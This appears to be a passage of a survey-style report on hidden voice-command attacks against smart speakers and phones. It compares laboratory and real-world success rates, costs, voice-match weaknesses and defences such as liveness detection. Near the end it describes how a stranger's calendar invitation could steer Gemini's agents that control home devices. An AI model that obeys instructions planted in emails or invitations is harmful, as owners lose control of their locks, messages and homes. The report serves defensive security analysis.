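In January 2019, Chen's team played Siri seven songs made to attack other companies' products. All seven worked, but by July none did. The researchers also tried eight songs with an ordinary spoken command mixed in, and Siri obeyed only one. They concluded that Apple had probably changed Siri to ignore speech with music in the background. If so, that one change stopped the calculated songs and most of the songs with ordinary spoken commands.

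An update can have this effect even if the company has never heard of the attack. In the 2021 transfer tests, a later version of DeepSpeech still recognised 140 of the 141 sounds for "where is my car", but only 23 of the 298 for the other four phrases, even though the researchers accepted a match anywhere in its ten most likely transcriptions.

An attacker with access to a matching online service can adapt the song again after each update. But an attacker who has published a video cannot alter the copies that other people have saved or reposted, and may not notice that the command has stopped working. Updates are a smaller problem for ultrasonic attacks because new software does not change the microphone. A recogniser that copes better with poor recordings may help ultrasonic attacks, although the maker can still add a software check for the traces that ultrasound leaves in a recording.

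### One public model in many products

Many companies build their speech recogniser by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain, and fine-tuning it on their own recordings. An attacker who can't inspect the finished product can still study the model it was built from.

Abdullah and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that this was an exception to their finding. Yuan and colleagues' altered songs, made for Kaldi, also worked on a recogniser from iFlytek, and the survey suggests that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same public model. Fine-tuning may leave the boundaries between phrases mostly where they were. That would explain why the attack in *TransferBreaker* still worked on models with up to 1,000 hours of additional training. Nafez and colleagues also propose a training method that companies could use to defend models built on public ones. It reduces the average error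 rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8 per cent.

An attack on one popular open-weight model could therefore affect many unrelated products, and a company's own updates may not stop it if they only repeat the fine-tuning. So far this applies to spoiled transcripts, and the iFlytek case comes closest to an example with planted commands. As with the backdoored models, companies that build their products on somebody else's model are the most exposed.

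### The cost in time, queries and expertise

| Attack | Queries to the target | Preparation | What a new target requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound carrying speech | None | Finding a suitable carrier frequency | A new frequency for some devices |
| Garbled speech, 2019 | About 10 | Seconds per sound | A few more trials |
| Music for playback over the air, Yakura and Sakuma | None, white-box | More than 18 hours per clip | The new model's parameters and a new calculation |
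| Devil's Whisper, Chen and colleagues | About 1,500 for ten commands, plus checks | Training a substitute, then adjusting each song | A new substitute for each recogniser |
| PhantomSound, Guo and colleagues | About 1,500 for a chosen phrase | 25 minutes | A recording of each victim's command |

Queries cost little. Devil's Whisper used recordings of about 25 seconds, so 1,500 of them come to just over ten hours of audio. At the $0.00001 per second that Guo and colleagues quote for Google's service, the total would be less than 40 cents, and even at a hundred times that price it would be under $40. Sending so many similar recordings could make the provider suspicious, but a provider with many business customers might not notice 1,500.

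Computing time is harder to estimate. Abdullah's survey lists 4.6 hours for Devil's Whisper, but in the original paper that is the length of the training audio. Devil's Whisper used a server with four graphics processors, which a small company or a determined hobbyist could afford.

Expertise is probably the larger obstacle. An attacker has to train a speech model, adapt the calculation to it and work out why a song that works as a file fails when played through a loudspeaker. Published code reduces the expertise needed. The code for Devil's Whisper was released, and the researchers who ran the 2021 transfer tests used it to make two commands that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services after only 100 rounds of adjustment. Most of those researchers already knew the method well, though, and a newcomer would also have to adapt code from 2020 to the recognisers of 2026.

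Making an attack stealthy takes more work. *Hearing Without Noticing?* argues that earlier attacks on black-box recognisers were not very stealthy in the physical world, and proposes choosing the music to suit the command. An attacker who does this has to match the song to both the recogniser and the listener.

An attacker can account for the model and the microphone by rehearsing on the same kind of smart speaker as the victim's, but the room is harder to prepare for. Chen and colleagues found that the volume, the distance and even the brand of loudspeaker could change the success rate considerably.

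## Do laboratory attacks work on products in use?

In October 2019, 49 of 50 commands hidden in songs by the Devil's Whisper attack worked in tests on five voice systems. In 2023, another team played songs made in much the same way to five assistants, and none of the commands worked. The contrast matters because most of the evidence on hidden commands comes from researchers testing their own attacks on equipment they chose.

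### From demonstration to exploitation

An attack has to pass six steps before it harms a stranger and pays the attacker.

| Step | What can fail |
|---|---|
| Sound file sent straight to the software | The recogniser never produces the phrase, or does so only after a change that people would hear |
| Loudspeaker in a quiet room | The loudspeaker and microphone alter the sound |
| Unfamiliar room | Echoes, background noise, distance or furniture spoil the signal |
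| Current commercial device | The wake-word detector ignores the sound, noise suppression removes it, or an update has changed the recogniser |
| An owner's real settings | The device is muted or locked, asks for a code, checks the voice, or controls nothing of interest |
| An attacker who profits | The command earns too little, exposes the attacker, or takes more work than an ordinary scam |

Many attacks can fail even at the early step from sound files to a loudspeaker. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) describes a search for nonsense phrases that the assistant would mistake for real commands. In about 2,000 tests with sound files, the researchers found 15. They then played these through a loudspeaker in 225 combinations with nonsense versions of the wake word. Four combinations worked, of which one turned on a light and three turned it red.

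A sound can also work on one play and fail on the next. In *Disappeared Command* (2022), repeating the same recording sometimes gave different results. The attack succeeded about 75 per cent of the time when the researchers played it aloud to commercial transcription services, and about 61 per cent of the time after they added sounds to mask it.

Many experiments are done only in a quiet room. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) recorded its attacks in a soundproof studio, using three loudspeakers and three phones. That is a sensible way to study the equipment, but it provides little evidence of how the attacks would work in a kitchen. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the phone's microphone faced the loudspeaker and the volume never changed. The attack raised the word error rate from 7 to 78 per cent, but it only spoiled transcripts and did not insert commands. The study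 left other rooms, distances and noise levels for later work.

A finished product also does things that a bare speech recogniser does not. *Alexa versus Alexa* describes two obstacles to attacking an Echo. The device lowered its volume, and a repeated command stopped working until the researchers moved the Echo, waited a few minutes or changed the pitch of the voice slightly. They solved both problems, but a video posted online cannot adjust itself in this way.

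Hardly anyone has measured the last two steps. Even in its household visits, *Alexa versus Alexa* used the researchers' own Echo and settings. An attacker profits only if the command earns enough to pay for the skilled work behind it.

### Old attacks on newer products

*Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of Alexa and Siri against several existing attacks, including those of Carlini and Wagner, Schönherr and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues. Both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. This is not surprising, since the sounds had been designed to fool other recognisers. The paper gives no figures for the test.

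"Adversarial Music" describes an attack on Alexa's wake-word detector. The researchers doubted that anyone could keep up with speech recognisers that Amazon and Google retrain so often. The detector seemed an easier target because it has to fit on a small device and changes less often. They built an imitation of it and composed guitar-like music to confuse it. When they played the music near a real Echo, the detector's score on a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 100 is perfect, fell from 92.5 to 11 per cent. The music could stop Alexa from responding to its owner, which is a nuisance, but it could not give Alexa a command.

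Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, came closest to an independent test. They considered six kinds of attack:

- cloned voices
- backdoors in voice match
- phrases that resemble a wake word
- garbled speech
- adversarial audio
- short sounds that alter an owner's own request

The researchers sent sound files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They also played sounds aloud to a Google Home, an Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. They did not test ultrasound or lasers.

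The table gives their results for attacks on speech recognition. Figures in the second column are out of 30 (ten files for each of the three services), and all others are out of ten. SpecPatch is a short sound played during the owner's request. SMACK changes the intonation of ordinary speech so that a recogniser mishears it.

| Attack | Files, out of 30 | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
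|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech, 2016 method | 28 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Garbled speech, reversed in tiny slices | 27 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Garbled speech, played at double speed | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Garbled speech, reversed and at double speed | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled speech, altered phases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Robust", made for DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
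| Devil's Whisper | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The online services accepted 52 per cent of the garbled files, but the devices obeyed only 6 per cent of the garbled sounds played from half a metre away at about 75 decibels. In 2016, the wake phrase "OK Google" was Carlini and colleagues' most successful garbled phrase, but by 2023 no recogniser accepted a garbled wake phrase.

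Devil's Whisper shows the sharpest drop. Google's and Microsoft's services each accepted all ten files, but no device obeyed any of them. To check whether the music was drowning out the command, Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary spoken commands into the same music at the same power. The recognisers understood every one. Wang and colleagues suspect that commercial devices clean up the sound before recognising it, which removes the calculated change but leaves real speech intact.

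### What still worked

SMACK was the main exception. Four of its ten sounds worked on the Google Home and three on Siri, although the researchers had made them for Google's online service. But SMACK can only make a recogniser mistake words for similar ones, so an attacker would need an innocent sentence that sounds much like the command. In one example, a recogniser transcribed "typhoon is coming" as "an iPhone is coming". Bixby also corrected some of these mistakes because the result made no sense.

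Phrases that resemble a wake word also worked well. Wang and colleagues list the three most effective phrases for each of four assistants, and these woke the device in 70 to 100 per cent of attempts. One that woke Siri was "Hay syrrie e". Anyone in the room might well hear it as "Hey Siri" too, so it is hardly hidden, and it only wakes the assistant.

The researchers tried to wake ten volunteers' locked phones with cloned voices. Voices cloned from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby. The best cloning method, which needs 20 or more recordings of the person, still failed at least half the time. Alexa woke to any voice because it did not check who was speaking.

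Wang and colleagues conclude that commercial systems resist these attacks better than earlier research had suggested, especially over the air. Their results support this for the attacks they tested, but ten sounds per device is a small sample. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6 per cent of tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the Devil's Whisper result, however, because the songs worked in 40 per cent of plays on Google Assistant in 2019. At that rate, ten straight failures would occur in fewer than one test in a hundred.

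The retest may not have copied the original exactly. Chen's team trained a substitute model for each target, whereas Wang and colleagues say they made their songs by "gradient estimation", a way of finding useful changes by querying the service. Songs that worked as files may have been less robust when played aloud. Three of the four researchers who ran the retest had also helped to create SpecPatch, and they reported that their own attack failed in all 80 tests.

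### Attacks on voice match

Some attacks impersonate an enrolled user. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, compared five of these on three smart speakers, from half a metre away. Their own attack takes eight seconds of the target's speech, uses voice conversion to generate more speech in that voice, and trains local models on the generated speech. It then mixes natural sounds, such as a running brook, into somebody else's speech until those models accept it as the target's. It sends no queries to the device.

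| Attack | Amazon Echo | Google Home Mini | Apple HomePod |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob | 0 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Occam | 5 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| SMACK | 7 of 48 | 2 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| QFA2SR | 12 of 48 | 5 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Duan and colleagues | 25 of 48 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Duan and colleagues write that FakeBob and Occam both scored zero on the Echo and the Google Home, but their table shows this only for FakeBob and lists five successes for Occam on the Echo. That is still far below the 100 per cent reported in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, the paper that introduced Occam. However, the 100 per cent figure is for planting words in online transcription, while Duan and colleagues measured how often the attack passed off a false identity on a smart speaker.

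Wang and colleagues also tested FakeBob. It fooled the models it was made for ten times out of ten but failed every time on Google Assistant, Siri and Bixby. They point out that to work over the air, FakeBob's added noise must be about as loud as the speech. Siri and Bixby often fail to recognize even their owner in such noise.

The evidence on voice match is mixed. In *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants*, He, Kundu and Ahamad (2024) cut recordings of 20 speakers into tiny pieces and joined them into commands such as "Alexa, ask Chevrolet to unlock my car". Alexa recognized 169 of the 180 commands and gave its highest voice-match score to 19 of the 20 imitated users. The check was not very strict, since Alexa also returned a medium or high score for 53 of 180 pairs in which the command came from a different speaker of the same sex.

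But He and colleagues fed the audio directly from a computer into Amazon's test page for developers, without a loudspeaker or microphone, so the experiment belongs to the first of the six steps. The enrolled users were also synthetic voices, as they were in Duan and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues enrolled real people and found voice match much harder to fool. Synthetic speech may vary less than a person's, which would make it easier to imitate.

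Duan and colleagues reported their attack to the manufacturers. Google confirmed the voice mismatch but closed the case because the attacker needs to place a malicious device near the speaker.

### Products from 2025 and 2026

No comparable retest of the assistants of 2025 and 2026, such as Alexa+ or the rebuilt Siri, has turned up among research preprints. Newer papers can give a different impression because they cite the old attacks in the present tense. *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes voice assistants as vulnerable to altered music, ultrasound and lasers. Its examples include CommanderSong, the 2018 attack that Yuan and colleagues tested on Kaldi.

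*Whispering Under the Eaves*, published in April 2025, reports the closest thing to a newer test. The researchers used a laptop to play ten altered recordings, three times each, to Google Assistant and Alexa on a Redmi phone and to Siri on an iPhone 13 Pro. Their privacy tool, AudioShield, did well against all three assistants. Sounds from rival tools often produced no transcript, mostly because they were too noisy for the assistant to recognise anything. The test shows that altered sound can still confuse an assistant over the air, but it involved no hidden commands.

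Nobody can therefore say with confidence how well Devil's Whisper or garbled speech would work on a speaker bought today. The 2023 results are the best available guide, but both the recognisers and the attacks have changed since then.

### How to read a success rate

*ALIF* describes an attack that garbles synthetic speech and reports an 80 per cent success rate on a third-generation Echo Dot. The researchers played ten commands ten times each and counted a command as a success if it worked at least once, which eight did.

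A 15 per cent chance of success on each play would be enough to produce that result. The headline figure also comes from the best of 14 versions of the attack, which averaged 51 per cent.

The loudspeaker stood 15 centimetres from the Echo. In a further test of seven commands in a bedroom, six worked at that distance, three at 50 centimetres and one at 2 metres. The volume setting stayed about the same, so the sound reaching the Echo fell from 76 to 57 decibels as the distance grew. An attacker could raise the volume, but people would be more likely to notice. With a different brand of loudspeaker, two commands worked at 30 centimetres and four at 2 metres, which shows how erratic results from so few commands can be.

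Reported success rates also depend on how researchers choose the sounds they test. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that sounds made on local models caused two commercial voice agents to misuse their tools in 58 and 65 per cent of cases. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers had selected 50 sounds that already worked on a local model. The rates therefore measure how often sounds that work on one system also work on another, rather than how often an attacker starting from nothing would succeed.

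An attack may count as a success when the assistant transcribes the command correctly, when the request reaches the right program or when a lamp actually turns off. In He and colleagues' study, success meant that an add-on written by the researchers received the right request, and no car was unlocked. Researchers may also have woken the assistant by hand, as in most of the DolphinAttack tests, so that the success rate doesn't cover the wake word. They may also have used an unlocked phone, which accepts commands that a locked one refuses.

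In an invented example, a team tries to hide 20 commands but abandons ten because the calculation never gives a usable sound. It plays the other ten to a smart speaker five times each, from 30 centimetres away, after waking the speaker by hand. Nine work at least once, so the team reports a success rate of 90 per cent.

| What the rate covers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested commands that worked at least once | 9 of 10 | 90% |
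| Plays that worked | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| The same, with the abandoned commands as failures | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| A hidden wake word that works half the time | 20% × 0.5 | 10% |
| A distance of 2 metres, which halves the successes again | 10% × 0.5 | 5% |
| Homes where half of the owners have a setting that blocks the command | 5% × 0.5 | 2.5% |

The 90 per cent success rate has fallen to one play in 40. However, an attacker would not pick a command at random. If their chosen command had worked in all five plays, the last three conditions would reduce its success rate from 100 to 12.5 per cent. The multiplication also assumes that the conditions are independent. A sound strong enough to work at 2 metres may also be better at waking the speaker, which would make the true rate higher.

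### Would a determined attacker do better?

Ten failed sounds are weak evidence that a criminal group would fail too. Researchers have small budgets, and a team that retests nine attacks cannot spend months on each. A group that wanted to control one model of speaker could buy several, produce hundreds of sounds and keep the few that worked best.

Attacks also improve. On the same Echo and at the same distance, FakeBob failed in all 48 attempts, while Duan and colleagues' attack succeeded 25 times. Testing with FakeBob alone would have made the Echo's voice match seem far stronger than it was. *ALIF* also reports progress against updates. It tested sound files made for four online services in October 2022, then retested them three months later. All of them still worked on Amazon's service, and between 74 and 94 per cent worked on the other three.

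Better speech recognition may even help some attackers. In *ALIF*'s tests, Amazon's service was the easiest to attack and coped well with noise, while Google's was the hardest to attack and coped worst with noise. *ALIF* suggests that a recogniser that understands poor recordings will also understand garbled commands, but five services are too few to confirm this.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the devices. Siri and Bixby resisted the attacks best but were also the worst at picking up their owners' speech. When a genuine wake phrase was only 5 decibels louder than the background noise, Google Assistant responded 70 per cent of the time, Siri 20 per cent and Bixby never. A company that makes its assistant respond better in noise, as owners want, may unknowingly remove some of this protection.

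This evidence makes a successful attack on a current product plausible, but does not demonstrate one. The figures for the improved attacks are also best cases, reported by their inventors for distances of 15 or 50 centimetres. The failed retests are strong evidence that a video could not take over whatever speaker happens to be in the room, but much weaker evidence that an attack would fail if the attacker knew which speaker the victim owned and had practised on the same model.

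## What can an accepted command do?

A hidden command that the assistant accepts has the same effect as an ordinary spoken request. It can often switch off a lamp, but the assistant may require a code, a recognized voice or an unlocked phone before it opens a door or sends a message. Owners can change many of these checks, so two people with the same speaker may face very different risks.

### What the assistants allow

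Alexa accepts voice purchases unless the owner restricts them. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit code, and *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* describes a setting that accepts orders only from recognised voices. That setting does not apply to Kindle books, Prime videos, skills or payments through Amazon Pay. The owner can also turn off voice purchasing by choosing "No one", according to *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*. These settings cover only purchases, so someone with a smart lock has to check separately whether Alexa requires a code to unlock it.

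Once a home has switched to Gemini for Home, everyone there can use it, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. That page covers lights, calendars and cameras but gives no rules for locks or purchases. For the older Google Assistant, Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* describes an optional PIN for locks, alarms and garage doors connected to Homey's smart-home hub. Gemini has been stricter on at least one device. In a 2025 forum post, *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell complained that a Pixel Watch would no longer open the garage door during a bike ride.

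Anyone can ask a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, for music, a timer or the news. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, the owner must set up voice recognition before using the speaker to control "secure accessories", and must also turn on the Personal Requests option before it will send messages or make calls. A recognised voice can, for example, unlock a smart door lock, according to GearBrain.

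On the iPhone, Siri asks for confirmation before sending a message unless the owner has turned this off, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27. The rebuilt Siri, still in beta, can also answer emails, send photos and move meetings, MacRumors reports. The guide mentions no similar confirmation setting for those actions.

| Action | Assistant | Check | Default | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
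| Lights | Gemini for Home | None beyond the wake phrase | Open to everyone in the home | 2026 |
| Searching camera history | Gemini for Home (top subscription) | Voice match, if the household manager requires it | Manager's choice | 2026 |
| Orders for goods | Alexa | Optional code or recognised voice | Allowed without a code | Undated help pages |
| Email | Alexa | Recognised voice | Check on | 2023 |
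| Calls | Alexa | None that stopped the test calls in *Alexa versus Alexa* | Allowed | 2022 |
| Messages | Siri on iPhone | Confirmation | Check on | 2026 |
| Email replies, photos, meetings | Rebuilt Siri on iPhone | Not stated | Beta version | 2026 |
| Messages, calls, calendar | Siri on HomePod | Recognised voice, sometimes approval on an iPhone | Off until set up | Undated, before iOS 27 |
| Locks | Siri on HomePod | Recognised voice, possibly approval on an iPhone | Off until set up | Undated, before iOS 27 |
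| Locks, alarms, garage doors | Google Assistant with a Homey hub | Optional PIN | No PIN until the owner sets one | Undated |
| Garage door with a PIN | Gemini on a Pixel Watch | Refused outright | Refused | 2025 |

### Voice match

When an owner enrols, the device stores a numerical summary of their voice. It then summarises each new speaker's voice in the same way, scores how similar the two summaries are, and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold.

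Wang and colleagues tested their cloned voices on SpeechBrain, an openly available voice-checking program, with a threshold of 0.25. Every cloning method passed, and the best ones scored over 0.5, so even doubling the threshold would not have stopped them. Siri and Bixby, which check how the owner says one particular phrase, resisted most of the same clones. Wang and colleagues suggest that these assistants learn the owner's speaking style as well as the sound of the voice, and that the clones did not copy that style well enough.

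A recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri" has the right voice, words and rhythm, so voice match would probably accept it. A flatmate could make one in an evening, but a stranger would find it much harder. McKee and Noever report that an inaudible command in a cloned voice got Siri to give the weather forecast on an iPhone. They give a single example, which is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' tests with ten volunteers.

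Early HomePods used to require the owner to authenticate on an iPhone or iPad before unlocking a door, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*. Recognising the owner's voice is more convenient, but somebody with a good recording of it might pass that check, whereas they could not pass the old one without the owner's phone. HomePod may still ask for approval on the phone, but Apple does not list which requests require it.

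Apple also advises owners to say "This is" followed by their name if Siri fails to recognise them. Apple does not say whether this is enough to allow Personal Requests. If it were, an attacker would need only the owner's first name.

Voice match often covers only a few actions. In 2023, Alexa used it for actions such as emails and purchases and accepted other commands from anyone, according to Wang and colleagues. They also describe tools that slightly alter a person's recordings so that cloning programs copy the voice badly. One of these, VSMask, is fast enough for live calls, but such tools cannot protect recordings already online.

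### Codes and confirmations

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the code is random and the assistant allows three attempts, an attacker has a 0.03 per cent chance of guessing it. With unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, trying every code would take about 28 hours. Many people choose a birthday or 1234, so an attacker who tried common codes first would do better.

A code protects less against a broadcast than against an attack on a single home. If a video tried the same random four-digit code in a million homes, it would match the code in about 100 of them, although the rest of the attack would still have to work there.

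The main weakness of a spoken code is that other people can hear it. Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Accidental Voice Purchasing with Amazon Alexa* warns owners not to order anything in front of their children, who would then know the PIN. An attacker who hides a microphone to listen to the assistant's replies, as in SurfingAttack, could also record the code, and a skill that impersonates Alexa could ask for it.

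Alexa can be set to require the purchase code only from voices it does not recognise, according to Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices*. The owner then says the code aloud less often, but an attacker with a convincing copy of the owner's voice does not need it.

Confirmation prompts mainly protect against mistakes. If Siri mishears a name, the owner can say no before the message goes out. An attacker can put a "yes" in the recording a few seconds after the command, but the recording can't adapt if the assistant takes longer than expected or asks something else. An attacker who can hear the assistant can avoid this problem by responding live.

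When an assistant asks about a message before sending it, the spoken question is often a better safeguard than the answer it requires, because the owner may hear it and wonder who asked to send a message. Apple lets owners choose silent responses, which remove this warning for anyone who isn't looking at the phone.

### Lock screens, warnings and switches

Siri and smart-home controls work on a locked iPhone by default, according to an older Gizmodo Australia article. Payment cards still require authentication. The iOS 15 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists Siri, home controls, replying to messages and returning missed calls among the features an owner can block on a locked phone. The iOS 26 edition still includes the menu for these choices.

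HomePod owners who block Siri on their iPhone's lock screen can't use Personal Requests on the speaker, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*. Keeping that feature therefore leaves the phone more exposed. A simpler protection is to put the iPhone face down, which stops it from responding to "Siri" or "Hey Siri". This should work however the sound arrives, including through a table.

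A lock screen does not protect a phone while its owner is using it, but the owner is then likely to notice a strange request on the screen.

Lights and sounds help only if somebody notices them and understands what they mean. The residents in *Alexa versus Alexa* noticed that their speaker was behaving oddly but blamed a bug. A notification is more specific. By default, an owner receives one on their iPhone or iPad after a HomePod carries out a Personal Request. It can reach an owner in another room, but it comes too late to stop a message from being sent. Google's Home app lists past requests, which can help an owner who is already suspicious.

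McKee and Noever also discuss attackers who take full control of a speaker's hardware and can change its lights, but such attackers have little need for hidden commands.

Many smart speakers have a switch or button that turns off the microphones, so the speaker cannot pick up garbled speech, ultrasound or a laser. It also cannot pick up its owner's voice, so few people would leave the microphones off all day. Turning them off before leaving the house is no inconvenience, and it blocks commands that an attacker might shout through the door while nobody is home. The switch does not protect against instructions in emails or other text.

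iPhone owners can stop the phone from listening for its wake phrase and start Siri with the side button instead. A hidden command would then have to arrive just after the owner had pressed the button.

### Detecting ultrasound and altered sound

Researchers have proposed defences that examine the sound itself. Amazon, Google and Apple mention none of them in these instructions to owners. The companies may use some privately, but there is no public evidence that they do.

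Ultrasound leaves traces in a recording. If *v* is the attacker's voice signal and *m* is how strongly it varies the ultrasound, the microphone recovers

k2 · (½ + *m*·*v* + ½·*m*²·*v*²)

The *v*² term rises and falls with the loudness of the speech, so part of it lies at very low frequencies, where a real voice has almost no energy. A program can look for this low rumble and check whether it follows the loudness of the speech. Roy and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind alongside their long-range attack. An attacker can weaken the rumble by reducing *m*, but that also weakens the recovered voice and shortens the range.

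A speaker with several microphones can also compare what each of them receives. Ultrasound travels in a narrow beam and fades quickly, so its strength should vary more between microphones than that of ordinary speech. A defence called EarArray uses the microphone array to detect ultrasonic attacks, but Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* that it was not designed for attacks at ordinary voice frequencies. Comparing microphones should also help against lasers, because a narrow beam reaches only one microphone while a voice reaches them all. A wider beam might reach several, but with less light on each.

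Adversarial audio needs a different defence. Wang and colleagues describe WaveGuard, which transforms each recording slightly, for example by removing some frequencies or storing the measurements less precisely. It then compares the transcripts of the original and transformed versions. Ordinary speech gives much the same text both times. But an adversarial change often stops working after the transformation, so the transcript may switch from "open the door" to the words people hear.

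To measure the difference, WaveGuard uses the character error rate:

(characters replaced + removed + added) / characters in the reference text

If the rate is above a chosen limit, the program treats the recording as an attack. Transforming the recording can sometimes also recover the original speech, which helps if somebody has tampered with the owner's request.

AudioPure adds a little noise to the recording and then uses a generative model to remove it. The noise disrupts the attacker's calculated change, and the model reconstructs something closer to natural speech.

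These methods work best against the quietest changes, which are also the most likely to fail in a real room. A sound made robust enough to survive echoes may also survive a mild transformation. The methods work poorly against ultrasound carrying a normal voice, because the recogniser receives ordinary speech that doesn't depend on finely calculated changes.

Current products may already have some of this protection by accident, if Wang and colleagues are right that the Devil's Whisper attack failed because the devices clean up the sound they pick up.

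A company can instead train its recogniser on adversarial examples. The Occam paper reports that this made its attack succeed less often, but the recogniser also became less accurate on clean speech, and training took more than ten times as long.

### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

Apart from lasers and vibrations through a table, most attacks that send a command to a microphone need some kind of loudspeaker. Liveness detection is meant to distinguish a loudspeaker from a live person. Some systems use ultrasound to detect mouth movements, while others require the owner to wear a sensor. Meng and colleagues designed ArrayID, which uses only the microphones already in a smart speaker.

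A mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound differently, so they produce different patterns across a ring of microphones. ArrayID measures how much the strength of each frequency varies between the microphones:

fingerprint = standard deviation of (log *y*₁, log *y*₂, …, log *y*ₙ)

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the strengths at the *n* microphones. With only two microphones, this measure changes a lot as the speaker moves, because one microphone may be much closer than the other or both may be equally far away. With a ring of microphones, some get closer as others get farther away, and the spread of distances hardly changes. In a simulation with six microphones, the spread varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre. The fingerprint therefore depends mostly on the source of the sound. A small neural network uses it, along with other features of the recording, to classify whether the sound came from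 a person.

Twenty people each spoke 20 different commands, often repeatedly, from distances of 0.6 to 2.4 metres. The researchers then replayed the recordings from the same positions through 14 devices, including phones, tablets and loudspeakers. They trained the system on half of the samples and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

ArrayID detected 99.94 per cent of replayed commands, wrongly accepting 13 of 22,539. It wrongly refused 40 of 10,241 genuine commands, or 0.39 per cent. It also caught all 100 attempts that used garbled speech made by Carlini and colleagues' 2016 method. Its accuracy, counting both kinds of mistake, fell under harder conditions.

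| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main test, with samples from every person in the training | 99.84% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| People walking as they spoke | 98.2% |
| People absent from the training | 92.97% on average, 74.53% for the worst |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |

The fall in accuracy for unfamiliar people matters because guests use smart speakers too. An owner could enrol in under three minutes by saying about 51 commands, and overall accuracy would still be 99.14 per cent. But a television can easily reach 65 decibels, so the system might work less well in the living room, where a hidden command is most likely to play.

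Meng and colleagues used development boards because commercial speakers don't give outsiders the raw sound from each microphone. They expected ArrayID to work on real products without major changes, but did not test this, and they did not test ultrasound. Liveness detection also has trouble with attacks that alter a living person's request. PhantomSound got past three liveness detectors, although ArrayID does not appear to have been one of them.

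Wang and colleagues write that smart speakers use microphone arrays to detect replayed sound, but they name no product that does. Their tests suggest that any such check was weak in 2023, because imitation wake words played through a portable loudspeaker woke four assistants.

### The cost of refusing the owner

In a household that gives 20 commands a day, a check that refuses 0.39 per cent of genuine commands would refuse one about every 13 days. If it refused 10 per cent in a noisy room, that would be two a day.

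Hidden commands are presumably very rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can make nearly every alarm false. If one command in a million were an attack, ArrayID would almost certainly catch it, but it would also refuse about 3,900 of the genuine commands in that million. Owners would learn to ignore the alarms.

A company can compare the harm prevented with the inconvenience. Let *p* be the share of commands that are attacks, *D* the share of attacks detected and *R* the share of genuine commands refused. *H* is the harm from one successful attack and *N* the nuisance of one refusal. The check is worthwhile if

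*p* × *D* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R* × *N*

With the figures above, a strict check is worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least about 3,900 times as bad as a refused request. Few people would accept that many refusals to prevent one unwanted change to a lamp, but people might accept them to prevent a burglary. Strict checks therefore make sense for locks and payments but not for lights. HomePod roughly follows this pattern, letting anyone play music or set timers but requiring a voice check for secure accessories.

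Strict checks on everyday requests annoy people. In *Must unlock iPhone for HomeKit to turn on a light in my home* (2026), an owner complains that Siri now requires an unlocked iPhone to turn on a light. Another post, *Siri will not read messages while phone is locked*, calls the refusal "ridiculous" because the owner wanted to use the phone hands-free. Such owners may turn the protection off altogether if they can find the setting.

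Liveness detection could also exclude people who cannot speak and who use a speech synthesiser to control their homes. Their commands always come from a loudspeaker, so a check that worked perfectly would refuse all of those commands. The maker could allow an exception, but an attacker could then try to use it.

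## Do language-model assistants raise the risk?

Older voice assistants matched each request to a limited set of commands. Gemini, Alexa+ and the rebuilt Siri use language models, which can interpret requests that no programmer anticipated. An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact wording of a command, and a badly transcribed command may still work.

The newer assistants also read emails, calendar entries and messages that other people wrote, and they can use several apps for one request. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini did this in early 2025. A central language model divided each request into tasks and gave them to agents, which are components with their own tools. One agent could read and change the calendar, another controlled lights, windows and boilers through Google Home, and a third could open apps and web pages on Android phones.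 A stranger's calendar invitation could therefore reach the same system that opened the windows.

### How an email becomes an instruction

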